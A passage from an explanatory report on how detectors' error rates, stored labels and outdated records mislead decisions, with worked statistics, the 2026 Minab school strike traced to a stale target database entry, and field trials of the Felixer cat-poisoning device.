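Srivastava notes that the trials must also be independent and come from the conditions in which the detector will work. The same quoll walking past the same camera a hundred times is much closer to one trial than to a hundred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of medical treatments, advises readers who see "no events" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. If the people checking the labels catch only half of the errors, the bound doubles to 6/n, and 30,000 apparently clean trials support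 only a claim that the error rate is below 1 in 5,000.

### Correcting a count

Known error rates can also correct a total. Let θ be the true share of targets and f the share of cases that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly. Then

f = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ step by step. The result is the Rogan-Gladen formula, after the authors of a 1978 paper:

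θ = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% flags 2% of cases, the true share of targets is 0.01 / 0.89, or about 1.1%. Of 10,000 cases, about 112 are targets, but the detector flags 200. About 101 of those flags are right and 99 are wrong. The formula is useful for estimating the number of cats, but not for checking whether the animal in front of the device is labelled correctly.

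When targets are rare, the estimate of their true share depends almost entirely on the specificity. If the specificity were 98.5% instead of 99%, the true share would be about 0.6%, half as large. At 98% the formula gives zero, since false positives alone would account for every flag, and below that it gives a negative number of targets. A test on 1,000 known non-targets measures the specificity far too imprecisely, leaving the true share between about 0.4% and 1.8% even if everything else is known exactly.

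People who use large language models to grade other models' answers have revived the formula, since such a judge is a detector with its own sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the raw count of correct answers is too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are correct, and too low when more are. Raw counts of rare targets tend to be too high because the targets' true share is far below the level at which the two kinds of error cancel out. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the correction becomes unstable when the formula's denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is small. The denominator is zero for a detector that flags targets and non-targets equally often.

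*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the language model GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used those rates to correct counts over 65,704 pairs. They carried the uncertainty in both rates through to the result, which is good practice because 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. The correction still assumes that the rates are the same across all the pairs.

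Uncorrected errors can distort correlations as well as totals. *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (Gautheron, Kidd and colleagues, 2025) compared human and automatic labels on 6,638 short recordings from devices worn by young children. In one neural-network classifier's labels, the amount a child spoke had a correlation of 0.39 with the amount other children spoke. In the human labels, the correlation was −0.01. The classifier was mistaking one child's voice for another's, so more speech from either child raised the count for both. Similarly, a camera that misidentifies quolls as cats would record cats wherever quolls are common, and someone might plan a poisoning campaign based on those records.

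### When the reference standard is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the reference standard used to check the labels is perfect. Suppose a detector flags exactly the 100 true targets among 10,000 cases. If the reference standard labels every target correctly but mislabels 1% of the non-targets as targets, it will label 199 cases as targets. The detector's measured sensitivity will then be about 50%, even though it made no errors.

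*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of error in human labels. Some cases are hard for everyone, such as a blurred picture. Some people have lasting habits or gaps in their knowledge, and anyone may slip when tired or distracted. Collecting more labels per case averages out the slips and some of the habits, but it doesn't help when a picture is so poor that every reviewer makes the same mistake.

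In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the error rates of several imperfect labellers without knowing the true answer for any case. The method starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority vote. It estimates each labeller's sensitivity and specificity against those answers, then recalculates the answers with more weight on the labellers who seem reliable. It repeats both steps until nothing changes. One careful labeller can therefore outweigh two careless ones.

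Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that investigators can estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests by applying both to two populations with different prevalences. In each population, a case can be positive on both tests, negative on both, positive on only the first, or positive on only the second. The shares of cases in these four groups must add up to one, so each population supplies three independent numbers, for six in total. There are also six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the prevalence in each population. The equations can therefore be solved, but only if each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations.

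In their basic forms, both methods assume that errors are independent once the true class is known. A labeller who gets a case wrong must make the next labeller no more likely to get it wrong. Hard cases break this assumption. Two people who look at the same dark video frame tend to make the same mistake, and the method counts their shared mistake as a correct answer. In the Rogan-Gladen example, 99 of 200 flags were wrong. If reviewers working from the same pictures wrongly confirmed 50 of them, the PPV would look like 75% instead of 50%. Later models add a difficulty for each case, but a second check on different evidence, such as a body, a biopsy or a visit to the site, is a better defence. (Reviewers who approve acts have error rates too, and the same methods can measure them.)

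### Finding wrong labels in a data set

Wrong labels in test data limit what a test can show. If 30 of the 30,000 items labelled as non-targets in a test set are actually targets, a perfect detector will flag all 30 and seem to have a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Nobody could use that set to confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000 without correcting its labels first.

Software can suggest which labels to recheck. The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues published in 2021. It splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained only on the others, so no label is checked by a model that was trained on it. A label is suspect if the model gives some other class a probability at least as high as it typically gives to members of that class.

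A model trained on the wrong labels is harder to use in this way, because a large network eventually memorises them and then reproduces them. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead examine which of the network's internal settings each example would change if training continued. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" would change a pattern of settings that is typical of neither cats nor dogs. If relabelling the picture as a cat makes the pattern more typical, the method flags the original label.

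The new method was tested on everyday photos with human labelling mistakes, after the network had memorised at least 99% of the wrong labels. On the worst set, where 39.4% of the labels were wrong, the method found 72% of them, and 97% of its flags were right. Checking for disagreement between the network's predictions and the labels found 1% of the wrong labels. Across 11 sets of photos with wrong labels, confident learning separated right from wrong labels about as well as the new method (an average AUC of 0.969 against 0.958, not a significant difference). However, its flags were right less often, 85% of the time against 94%, and it needed about 23 minutes of computing instead of 14 seconds. The new method was much weaker on text, with an average AUC of 0.723. These figures come from a preliminary paper by the method's own developers, so they may not hold up elsewhere.

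Finding wrong labels and counting them are different tasks, and Li and colleagues give the identity that connects them:

share flagged = true share of wrong labels × (share of wrong labels found / share of flags that are right)

If a method flags as many correct labels as it misses wrong ones, its count of wrong labels will still be right, because the two kinds of mistake cancel out. In a set of food photos from the web, confident learning flagged 19.8% of the labels and 19.2% were actually wrong, but fewer than half of its flags were right. Deleting the flagged photos would have removed more correctly labeled photos than mislabeled ones.

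Deleting examples flagged as mislabeled may mostly remove correct examples of rare classes. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, built a small artificial data set in which one class made up 10% of the examples and each class had five wrong labels. The ten labels that an uncalibrated method rated least reliable all belonged to the rare class. Models tend to be underconfident about classes with few training examples, so correct labels in those classes look wrong. After calibration, the method correctly flagged examples from both classes. In detection, the targets and the protected animals that resemble them are usually rare, so someone should look at the flagged pictures before deleting any.

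### Combining a large count with a small audit

An operator often has a detector's labels for a huge number of cases and careful checks of only a few. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. In a later version, the estimated share of targets is

audited share + λ × (share flagged in all cases − share flagged in the audited sample)

If the audited sample happens to contain too many flags, it probably contains too many targets as well, and the second term lowers the estimate by an amount that depends on the weight λ. Suppose the detector flags 2.0% of all cases, and a random audit of 1,000 cases finds 13 targets and 21 flags. If λ is 0.5, the estimate is 1.3% + 0.5 × (2.0% − 2.1%), or 1.25%.

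The number of audited cases saved depends on the weight. In the Rogan-Gladen example, where about half of the detector's flags are wrong, a weight of 1 makes the estimate hardly more precise than the audit alone. A weight of about one half cuts the variance by about 45% if there are very many unaudited cases, so about 550 audited cases give the same precision as 1,000 would with the audit alone.

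Prediction-powered inference requires no assumptions about the detector's errors, which can vary with the weather or the species, as long as the audit is a random sample of the cases in question. Rogan-Gladen can reuse error rates from an older or unrepresentative test, but only if those rates still hold. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can go wrong when the audited cases come from a different population. Suppose an auditor samples a site where 5% of cases are targets and uses that audit to estimate the share at a site where 1% are. The detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity at both. With the weight λ set to 1, prediction-powered inference gives about 1.4%, and a lower weight gives a worse estimate. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 1%. But if the new site has more look-alikes, neither method is reliable without a fresh audit there.

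Prediction-powered inference also needs a fair number of human labels. Gautheron and colleagues found it too inflexible for their study, in which nobody could label a whole day's recording by hand, so they modelled the children's speech and the classifier's errors together instead. They report that this can recover unbiased estimates but is not foolproof.

### Drift and subgroups

Even a good estimate of the error rates can become invalid through drift, a change over time in the cases or the equipment. For example, a lens may become dirty or a new species may move into the area. The share of cases flagged is the easiest thing to monitor, but it isn't enough to identify what has changed. Suppose the detector in the Rogan-Gladen example starts to flag 3% of cases instead of 2%. If its error rates are the same as before, the targets have doubled to about 2.2% of cases, and the PPV has risen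 from 50% to 67%. If the targets are as rare as before and the specificity has slipped from 99% to 98%, the PPV has fallen to about 34%. More poisoning might be justified in the first situation, but the device should be switched off in the second. Only a fresh check of actual cases can show which has happened.

Small repeated audits are slow to detect a change in rare errors. If the false positive rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a monthly check of 300 non-targets has about a 26% chance of finding any errors. Selective checking adds another problem because it leaves some labels hidden. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that hidden labels can make the link between a case's features and its true class seem to have changed when it has not. An audit for drift therefore has to draw its cases at random, by the same method each time, or a change in who gets checked will look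 like a change in the detector.

An overall figure can also hide a group for which the detector works badly. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on the safety of medicines, applies the rule of three separately to groups such as those defined by sex or age. Suppose a poisoning device has completed 30,000 trials without an error, 29,700 with rabbits and 300 with quolls. The upper bound on the error rate is 1 in 10,000 for all animals together, but 1 in 100 for quolls. If the device moves to a valley where most of the passing animals are quolls, the relevant bound is 1 in 100. Establishing a bound of 1 in 10,000 for quolls would take 30,000 independent encounters with them, and a threatened species may not have that many members in the district. The operator then has to plan for the error rate that the trial could not rule out.

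## How an uncertain label becomes a recorded fact

Error rates from a trial apply to a label when the detector produces it. Somebody may act on that label months or years later, when it can be much less likely to be right, even though the detector has not changed. The score may be missing from the record. Another system may hold a copy that was never corrected, or people may use the label for a purpose nobody tested. The animal, patient or building may also have changed since the label was produced.

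### A label without its score

Suppose a network of cameras has labelled many animals as cats, with calibrated scores. Half of the labels have a 99% chance of being right and half have a 61% chance, so the PPV is 80%. As in the earlier example, poisoning a cat has a value of 10 and poisoning another animal has a value of −100, so an operator should poison an animal only if the chance that it is a cat is above 90.9%.

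| What the operator knows | What the operator does | Average value per label |
|---|---|---|
| Label and score | Poisons only the 99% cases | 4.45 |
| Label and overall PPV | Poisons nothing | 0 |
| Label alone, taken as certain | Poisons everything | −12 |

The detector performs equally well in every row. An operator who knows the PPV but not the scores avoids killing the wrong animal but lets every cat go. An operator who treats the label as a fact kills the wrong animal one time in five.

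Humpherys and Jones call this loss "hardening". A system hardens a prediction when it replaces a set of probabilities with the most likely label. In their invented chest-pain case, described earlier, the software gives the patient five possible diagnoses. A separate table gives the share of people with each diagnosis who die or have a cardiac arrest within 30 days.

| Diagnosis | Probability | Risk with that diagnosis | Probability × risk |
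|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux or similar | 52% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Acute coronary syndrome (blocked blood flow to the heart) | 18% | 15% | 2.70% |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) | 8% | 10% | 0.80% |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | 4% | 50% | 2.00% |
| Total | 100% | | 5.57% |

The most likely diagnosis is reflux, so a system that stores only the label looks up the risk for reflux, which is 0.1%. Adding up the last column gives a total risk of 5.57%, more than fifty times as high. Of 1,000 patients with these probabilities, about 56 would die or have a cardiac arrest, and 55 of those would be among the 300 with a serious cause. Aortic dissection has a probability of 4%, yet it accounts for 20 of the 56.

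Recording only a label loses detail, and storing the top score next to it recovers only part of it. Suppose two patients have the same leading diagnosis, which has a 70% probability and carries a 1% risk. If the first patient's other 30% falls on a condition with a 2% risk, that patient's overall risk is 1.3%. If the second patient's falls on a condition with a 90% risk, the overall risk is 27.7%.

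The rest of the gap comes from confusing people who have a diagnosis with people whom the software has labelled with it. People labelled with reflux die more often than people who have reflux, because the labelled group includes patients whose clots or torn arteries were missed. A hospital that stores only labels can correct this mistake by following up the patients with each label and using their actual death rate instead of the rate for the disease. But it can't tell which patients in the group are at high risk.

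Recording an uncertain label as fact can also overstate a risk, which matters more when the action is surgery. Suppose a lesion has a 60% chance of belonging to a category in which 50% of lesions are cancers, and a 40% chance of belonging to one in which 1% are cancers. Its risk of being cancer is 30.4%, but if only the more likely category is recorded, the risk appears to be 50%.

In some cases the most likely label is enough to estimate risk. Humpherys and Jones show that the error from using only that label cannot exceed the combined probability of the other categories, multiplied by the largest difference in risk between any of them and the leading one. They apply this to BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's categories for breast scans, assuming that cancer is present in 1% of category 3 lesions ("probably benign") and 6% of category 4A lesions ("low suspicion"). If software gives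 a lesion a 70% chance of being category 3 and a 30% chance of being 4A, the error can be up to 1.5 percentage points. The lesion's risk is 2.5%, above the 2% ceiling for category 3. If the chances are 90% and 10%, the error is at most half a percentage point, and the label alone correctly places the lesion's risk below 2%.

The full calculation assumes that once the diagnosis is settled, nothing else about the patient affects the risk, so it can understate the risk for a frail patient with a clot, which may be far higher than the 10% in the table. Humpherys and Jones accept that the calculation can then be less accurate than a well-chosen label. Their figures are all hypothetical and don't show that doctors make better decisions when they see probabilities.

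A record can be useful without listing every probability. Suppose a hospital sends an insurer only the two harmless diagnoses, but adds that 30% of the probability lies on other conditions with risks between 10% and 50%. The insurer can then calculate that the overall risk is between 3.1% and 15.1%. Since it pays for a scan when the risk is above 2%, it can approve the scan without seeing the rest of the list. Most records don't state how much probability lies on unlisted conditions, and the diagnosis codes in insurance requests have no place for it.

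### Reuse in another place or for another purpose

A label that is reliable where it was tested can be misleading elsewhere. Humpherys and Jones continue the BI-RADS example with software built at a site where 90% of the lesions are in category 3 and 10% in 4A. A diagnostic clinic where the split is 60 to 40 then uses the software unchanged. The odds of category 4A are six times as high at the clinic, so a lesion that the software gives a 30% chance of being 4A really has a 72% chance. For the same scan, the most likely category changes from 3 to 4A, and the risk of cancer rises from 2.5% to 4.6%.

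If the software has already corrected for the local share of 4A lesions, correcting again is wrong. A doctor at the original site might treat the 30% as fresh evidence and combine it with the 10% share of 4A lesions there. That counts the 10% twice and lowers the estimated chance of 4A to about 4.5%. Humpherys and Jones remark that AI displays rarely make clear whether the number shown already includes this correction.

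Using a label for a new purpose can do as much damage as using it in a new place. Camera records that are good enough for estimating the number of cats may be far too unreliable for choosing which animals to poison. In Robert Dillon's case, a face search returned a lead for an investigator to check, and the same result, no more reliable than before, later appeared in a request for an arrest warrant.

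### Labels that return as training data

Developers often train the next version of a detector on the current version's labels. The detector described earlier flags 200 of 10,000 cases, 101 correctly and 99 incorrectly. If nobody checks the flags, about half of the "targets" in the new training data are not targets, and the next detector will learn to flag more cases like them.

Testing on the same labels would make this worse. A perfect replacement would seem to have a sensitivity of only about 50%, while one that repeated all the old detector's mistakes would score 100%, so a developer who trusted the test would pick the worse detector.

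*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018), the best-known analysis of such a loop, studies systems that send police to places with many recorded crimes. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but by chance the records show 60 crimes in one and 40 in the other. The police send 60% of their patrols to the first district, and those patrols find about 60% of the new crimes there. The records stay at 60 to 40, which seems to confirm the original split. In the paper's model, if one district actually has slightly more crime, it eventually gets nearly all the patrols.

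Ensign and colleagues found that crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. They propose giving a discovered crime less weight the more likely the police were to patrol that district. This works because the police know how they allocated patrols. A hospital often can't make the same correction, because it doesn't know exactly why a doctor tested one patient and not another.

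Later work has studied models that generate text or images, which can also learn from their own output. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that repeated training on generated data makes a model lose the rare cases first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers can prevent this collapse by keeping the original human data and adding the generated data to it. For a cat detector, the equivalent would be to keep a set of pictures that people have checked, especially those of quolls.

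### Old labels and corrections that do not arrive

A label can become wrong without anyone making a mistake. Suppose that a record of a military site is 99% likely to be right on the day an analyst enters it, and that 2% of such sites change use each year. After ten years the chance that the label is right is 0.99 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 81%. It falls below 0.909 after little more than four years, and the entry in the database looks exactly as it did on the first day. (The 2% is invented. A real figure would have to come from rechecking a random sample of old records.)

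Anyone allowing for a record's age needs to know when somebody last compared it with the real site. The date of the last edit can be misleading, since a clerk may have changed only the spelling of a name.

Even when somebody notices a change, the correction has to reach every copy of the label. If each of five copies independently has a 90% chance of receiving it, at least one stays wrong about 41% of the time. The remaining wrong copies may then seem to confirm one another, although they share one source.

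### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The fullest account of the causes is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which relies on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. It reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 teachers killed, and Amnesty International's count of 156 people killed, including 120 children.

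The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and its building had once been part of that base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, the watchtowers were gone and the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The school had also had an online presence for years. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the main American target database, still classified the building as part of the base.

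That classification was probably correct when somebody first entered it. The blog post *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* conjectures that one database entry covered the whole compound. If so, the label would have applied to the school once it opened on part of that land, even if nobody mistook the school for a barracks.

In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the building went through several reviews and nobody updated its entry. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At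 least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the main one.

The error might have stayed harmless if nobody had needed a long list of targets quickly. In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command carried out the attack using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff choose and coordinate strikes. The Minab site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

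Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials called this over-reliance on AI. It isn't clear where the expectation came from, but software that combines so many sources may look as if it also checks them against each other. Even if Maven did, it could have used the 2019 note to flag the old label only if it had received the note.

CNN's sources give a somewhat different account. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, summarises CNN's report that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old records, but senior commanders set them aside to move quickly. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed ones largely unverified. That order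 makes sense for tracking locations, but it can miss changes in how a building is used.

Both accounts can be true. An alert that a record is old doesn't show what has changed, and if many records carry the same alert, it gives no reason to check any particular one. The analyst's note contained the fact that mattered, but it apparently never reached the people choosing targets. To act on the general warning, the commanders would have had to check many sites when they were under the most pressure to finish.

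Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site. Officials don't know whether a review would have raised doubts. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone began an optional check of the intelligence behind the target. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody cross-checked the target with Israel's military. Just Security notes that American doctrine requires current data and doesn't let officers simply accept a database's classification. But a lawyer who reviewed the strike using the same outdated classification would not have found the error.

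The military justified its haste by saying it wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Delaying the whole attack may have weakened it, but delay was much less likely to matter for one building at the edge of a base, which could not move and whose new use was visible in commercial satellite images. Even a small chance that the label was wrong would have justified looking at a recent picture.

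Minab is much stronger evidence about stored labels and the people who use them than about detectors. The wrong label came from a database entry, and no published account traces it to a machine learning system. Machine learning may have contributed to what followed. The Decoder reports that Maven included Claude, a language model from Anthropic, and that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military officials and others who blame the people who compile target lists, saying that analysts missed the changes or failed to add public information about the school to the database.

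No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned. A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. The new function suggests that the check some staff had relied on was possible to build, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective.

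Nearly everything known about the causes comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not released its report. Cohen reported in a July CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. The Defense Intelligence Agency had not begun its usual full review of the intelligence by early July. An official told CNN that the investigation had replaced that review, while another source said both could have happened at the same time.

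United Nations investigators have since concluded that the United States failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". They also found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials meant to withhold the Pentagon's report on the strike until after the elections at the earliest. Without that report, nobody outside the military can tell whether the entry for the school carried an alert, or whether the people who approved the strike saw one.

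## Environmental cases: devices that identify and kill animals

People approved the strike on the Minab school, but some pest-control devices identify and kill animals with nobody present. Any protection against a wrong label must therefore come from the device, the poison or the choice of site.

The Felixer, an Australian machine, stands beside a track and fires poison gel onto the fur of passing feral cats and foxes. Each shot contains 8 milligrams of sodium fluoroacetate (1080). A cat that has been hit licks off the gel while grooming and dies, usually within about a day. The case for killing feral cats is strong because they have contributed to most of the roughly 30 extinctions of native mammals since Europeans settled in Australia.

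Early Felixers identified targets with fixed rules rather than machine learning. *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* (Rickards, Read and colleagues, 2022) describes these rules, which use four laser range-finders arranged in a diamond. An animal counts as a target if it breaks two of the beams at the same moment and at about the same distance, passes below the top beam, blocks the bottom beam for no longer than a walking cat's legs would, and moves at roughly the speed of a cat or fox. Quolls usually don't count as targets because their legs are so short that their bodies block the bottom beam. Later Felixers add a camera with AI image recognition.

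### The Western Australian trial

Wayne, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23*, tested the laser version of the Felixer in the jarrah forests of south-western Australia. They first ran it in photo-only mode, a form of shadow mode, and then armed up to eight devices at a time in four areas of about 14,000 hectares each. The device has a standard setting and a conservative one that adds checks on height, speed and leg movement. The standard setting catches more cats but makes more errors.

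Multiplying the published rates by the number of detections gives the number of correct target labels, with photo-only and armed running combined:

| | Conservative | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Detections of other identifiable animals | 4,296 | 3,733 |
| Wrongly labelled as targets | 1 | 28 |
| Error rate per detection | 0.02% | 0.75% |
| Detections of cats and foxes | 344 | 68 |
| Correctly labelled as targets | 117 | 31 |
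| Share of target labels that were wrong | 0.8% | 47% |

In standard mode, the device mislabeled fewer than 1% of animals other than cats and foxes as targets, but nearly half of its target labels were wrong because these other animals outnumbered cats and foxes by 55 to 1. In conservative mode the ratio was only 12 to 1, which is part of why a smaller share of its target labels were wrong. At that ratio, about 17% of the target labels in standard mode would have been wrong.

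The error rate also depended on the site. On the standard setting, 21 of 33 target labels (64%) were wrong when the devices only took photos, compared with 7 of 26 (27%) once they were armed. Wayne's team had put some of the photo-only devices where small wallabies called tammars were plentiful, to test them hard. Before arming the devices at another site, the team moved one away from a spot busy with woylies, rabbit-sized relatives of kangaroos. On the conservative setting, the armed devices made 66 target labels, all correct.

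Australia's pesticides regulator, the APVMA, limits false firings to 0.5% of the images of non-target animals. In principle, this is the kind of limit that *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology* (Ammar, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) recommends, a performance threshold that users help to set in advance to match the risk of the decision. But the limit applies to errors per detection, so the armed standard trial, with 7 errors in 1,645 detections (0.43%), would have passed even though more than a quarter of its target labels were wrong.

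The official figure for that trial is even lower, at 0.06%, because the regulator exempts woylies and western grey kangaroos, which tolerate the poison well. The calculation leaves out the six errors on those two species but keeps their 762 detections in the total. Removing those detections too gives 1 error in 883 detections, or 0.11%, which is still comfortably within the limit but almost double the official figure.

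When armed, the device also missed most passing cats. It targeted cats in 31% of detections on the conservative setting and 42% on the standard one, though the second figure is only 5 of 12 detections. In photo-only mode, the rates were higher, at 52% and 65%. Wayne and colleagues think this is because a cat that meets a harmless device keeps coming back and gets used to walking past it side-on, which makes it easy to recognise. An armed device kills the cat or frightens it off the first time. If they are right, photo-only trials overestimate how often an armed device will target a passing cat.

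A cat that the device missed often passed it again. Over trials of 10 to 15 weeks, the armed devices eventually targeted between a third and all of the individual cats that passed them. But cat activity fell significantly relative to a comparison site in only one of the four trials, and in that trial the difference came mainly from a rise at the comparison site. New cats seem to have moved in quickly, and a correct shot achieves less if another cat soon takes over the territory.

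### Why the misidentified animals were expected to live

In the earlier example, an operator needed a 90.9% chance of being right before poisoning an animal. The conservative setting is well above that threshold, but the standard setting, at 53%, is far below it and would have been hard to defend with a poison that killed every animal it hit.

1080 is far more dangerous to cats and foxes than to many native Australian animals. For an adult of average weight, the table shows the dose that kills half the animals that swallow it and how many full shots of gel would supply that dose.

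| Animal | Dose that kills half | Shots needed |
|---|---|---|
| Feral cat | 1.5 mg | 0.2 |
| Woylie | 155 mg | 19 |
| Western grey kangaroo | 1,904 mg | 238 |
| Tammar wallaby | 66 mg | 8 |
| Western brush wallaby | 56 mg | 7 |
| Chuditch (western quoll) | 9.8 mg | 1.2 |
| Rabbit | 0.64 mg | 0.08 |

All 29 wrong labels were for the woylie, the kangaroo and the two wallabies. To be killed, one of these animals would have to take at least seven direct hits and lick off all the gel within about a day. This is unlikely because the device cannot fire again for two minutes, the nearest other device was usually more than three kilometres away, and an animal that has just been shot would probably leave. The armed devices fired at four woylies, which got only some gel on their tails.

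The poison therefore acts as a safeguard largely independent of the detector, because a woylie's tolerance doesn't depend on whether its gait resembles a cat's. But this protection varies a great deal between species, and the chuditch has almost no margin. The dose that kills half of chuditch is 7.1 milligrams per kilogram, which a single full shot reaches in any animal lighter than about 1.1 kg. The average adult weighs 1.39 kg, and some animals die at lower doses. The chuditch's main protection is the detector, which made no errors in 503 detections. By the rule of three, this is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.6%.

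Traps and poison baits, the alternatives to the Felixer, also reach animals other than cats. In the same forests, specialists who set leg-hold traps on raised platforms caught 33 native animals in 1,013 trap nights, and four of those animals died. When managers laid poison baits, other animals took at least two thirds of the baits and cats took about one in a thousand. On this evidence, the Felixer is much safer than either method in the jarrah forest, even on its standard setting.

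### Moving the device to other places

Error rates and tolerance to poison vary from site to site. Rickards and colleagues ran laser Felixers in photo-only mode, mostly in Tasmania, and recorded 4,376 passes by identifiable animals. The devices targeted cats in 48% of passes. They made one error in 507 passes by spotted-tailed quolls and none in 154 by eastern quolls. But they targeted Tasmanian devils in 23.1% of 528 passes, or about 122 times, because a devil resembles a cat in size, shape and gait. They also targeted wombats in 3 of 25 passes and eastern grey kangaroos in 3 of 45, though these samples are very small.

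A wrong shot would also have done more harm. The half-lethal dose for a devil is 4.2 milligrams per kilogram, so one full shot could kill a young devil weighing less than about 1.9 kg. For the western grey kangaroo, the half-lethal dose is 47 milligrams per kilogram, but for the eastern grey it is 0.29, about 160 times lower. A shot that would have little effect on the largest western grey could kill a 27 kg eastern grey if the animal licked off all the gel. It is unknown how much gel a wrongly targeted animal would swallow.

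Engineers designed the Felixer for the desert, but it was later also used on Kangaroo Island and in the rainforests of far north Queensland. There it fired on koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs, according to *The bush turkey among the cats* (Reardon-Smith, 2025), an anthropologist's account of fieldwork with the rangers who use it. The account gives no counts, so error rates can't be calculated, but the misfirings show that a rule for a cat-like shape moving in a cat-like way fits many more animals in some places than in others.

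The makers responded by fitting the devices with AI cameras. According to Reardon-Smith, rangers and ecologists still have to train the AI in each new setting, and before arming the device they generally run it in camera-only mode for several months, until it stops misidentifying other species. One national parks employee told her that "everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm." At a quiet site, very few protected animals may pass the device even over several months.

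Equipment faults can also cause errors. Wayne's team mention an earlier study in which a laser Felixer misidentified tammars because a rock was blocking one of its sensors. In the rainforest, heavy rain splashed mud onto the camera and sensors until a ranger stood the unit on a large piece of artificial grass. Faults like these can appear after testing ends.

### A model in which a better trap wipes out the bird it should protect

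A detector can do more damage as its surroundings change, even if its error rates stay constant. Godsoe and Postlethwaite (2025) describe a mathematical model of an AI-guided trap in New Zealand meant to kill ship rats, which threaten some populations of the weka, a large flightless bird. The trap can fail to recognise a rat and let it go, or mistake a weka for a rat and kill the bird.

The first case is a cautious trap that misses 70% of rats and misidentifies 1% of weka. It results in many fewer rats and slightly more weka than no trapping. As the trap gets better at recognising rats, rat numbers fall further and weka numbers rise. Past some point, both species suddenly go extinct, even though the trap is no worse at recognising weka.

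Traps can kill weka more often once rats are scarce, because a trap needs time to reset after each kill. While rats are common, the traps are often full and can't kill anything else.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers, separate from their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose that r rats a night would enter an open trap, that the trap kills a share s of them, and that each kill puts it out of use for T nights. For every night that it is open, the trap makes s × r kills and so loses T × s × r nights. The share of the time that it is open is therefore

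A = 1 / (1 + T × s × r)

This ignores the few nights lost to weka. Suppose also that each weka would enter a trap ten times a year if the traps were always open. With a 1% error rate, the traps kill about 10% × A of the weka each year. The table uses T = 5 nights and assumes weka breed more successfully when there are fewer rats.

| | No traps | Trap recognises 30% of rats | Trap recognises 90% of rats |
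|---|---|---|---|
| Rats per night at an open trap | – | 2 | 0.1 |
| Share of time the trap is open | – | 25% | 69% |
| Yearly weka growth before trap deaths | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Weka killed by traps each year | 0 | 2.5% | 6.9% |
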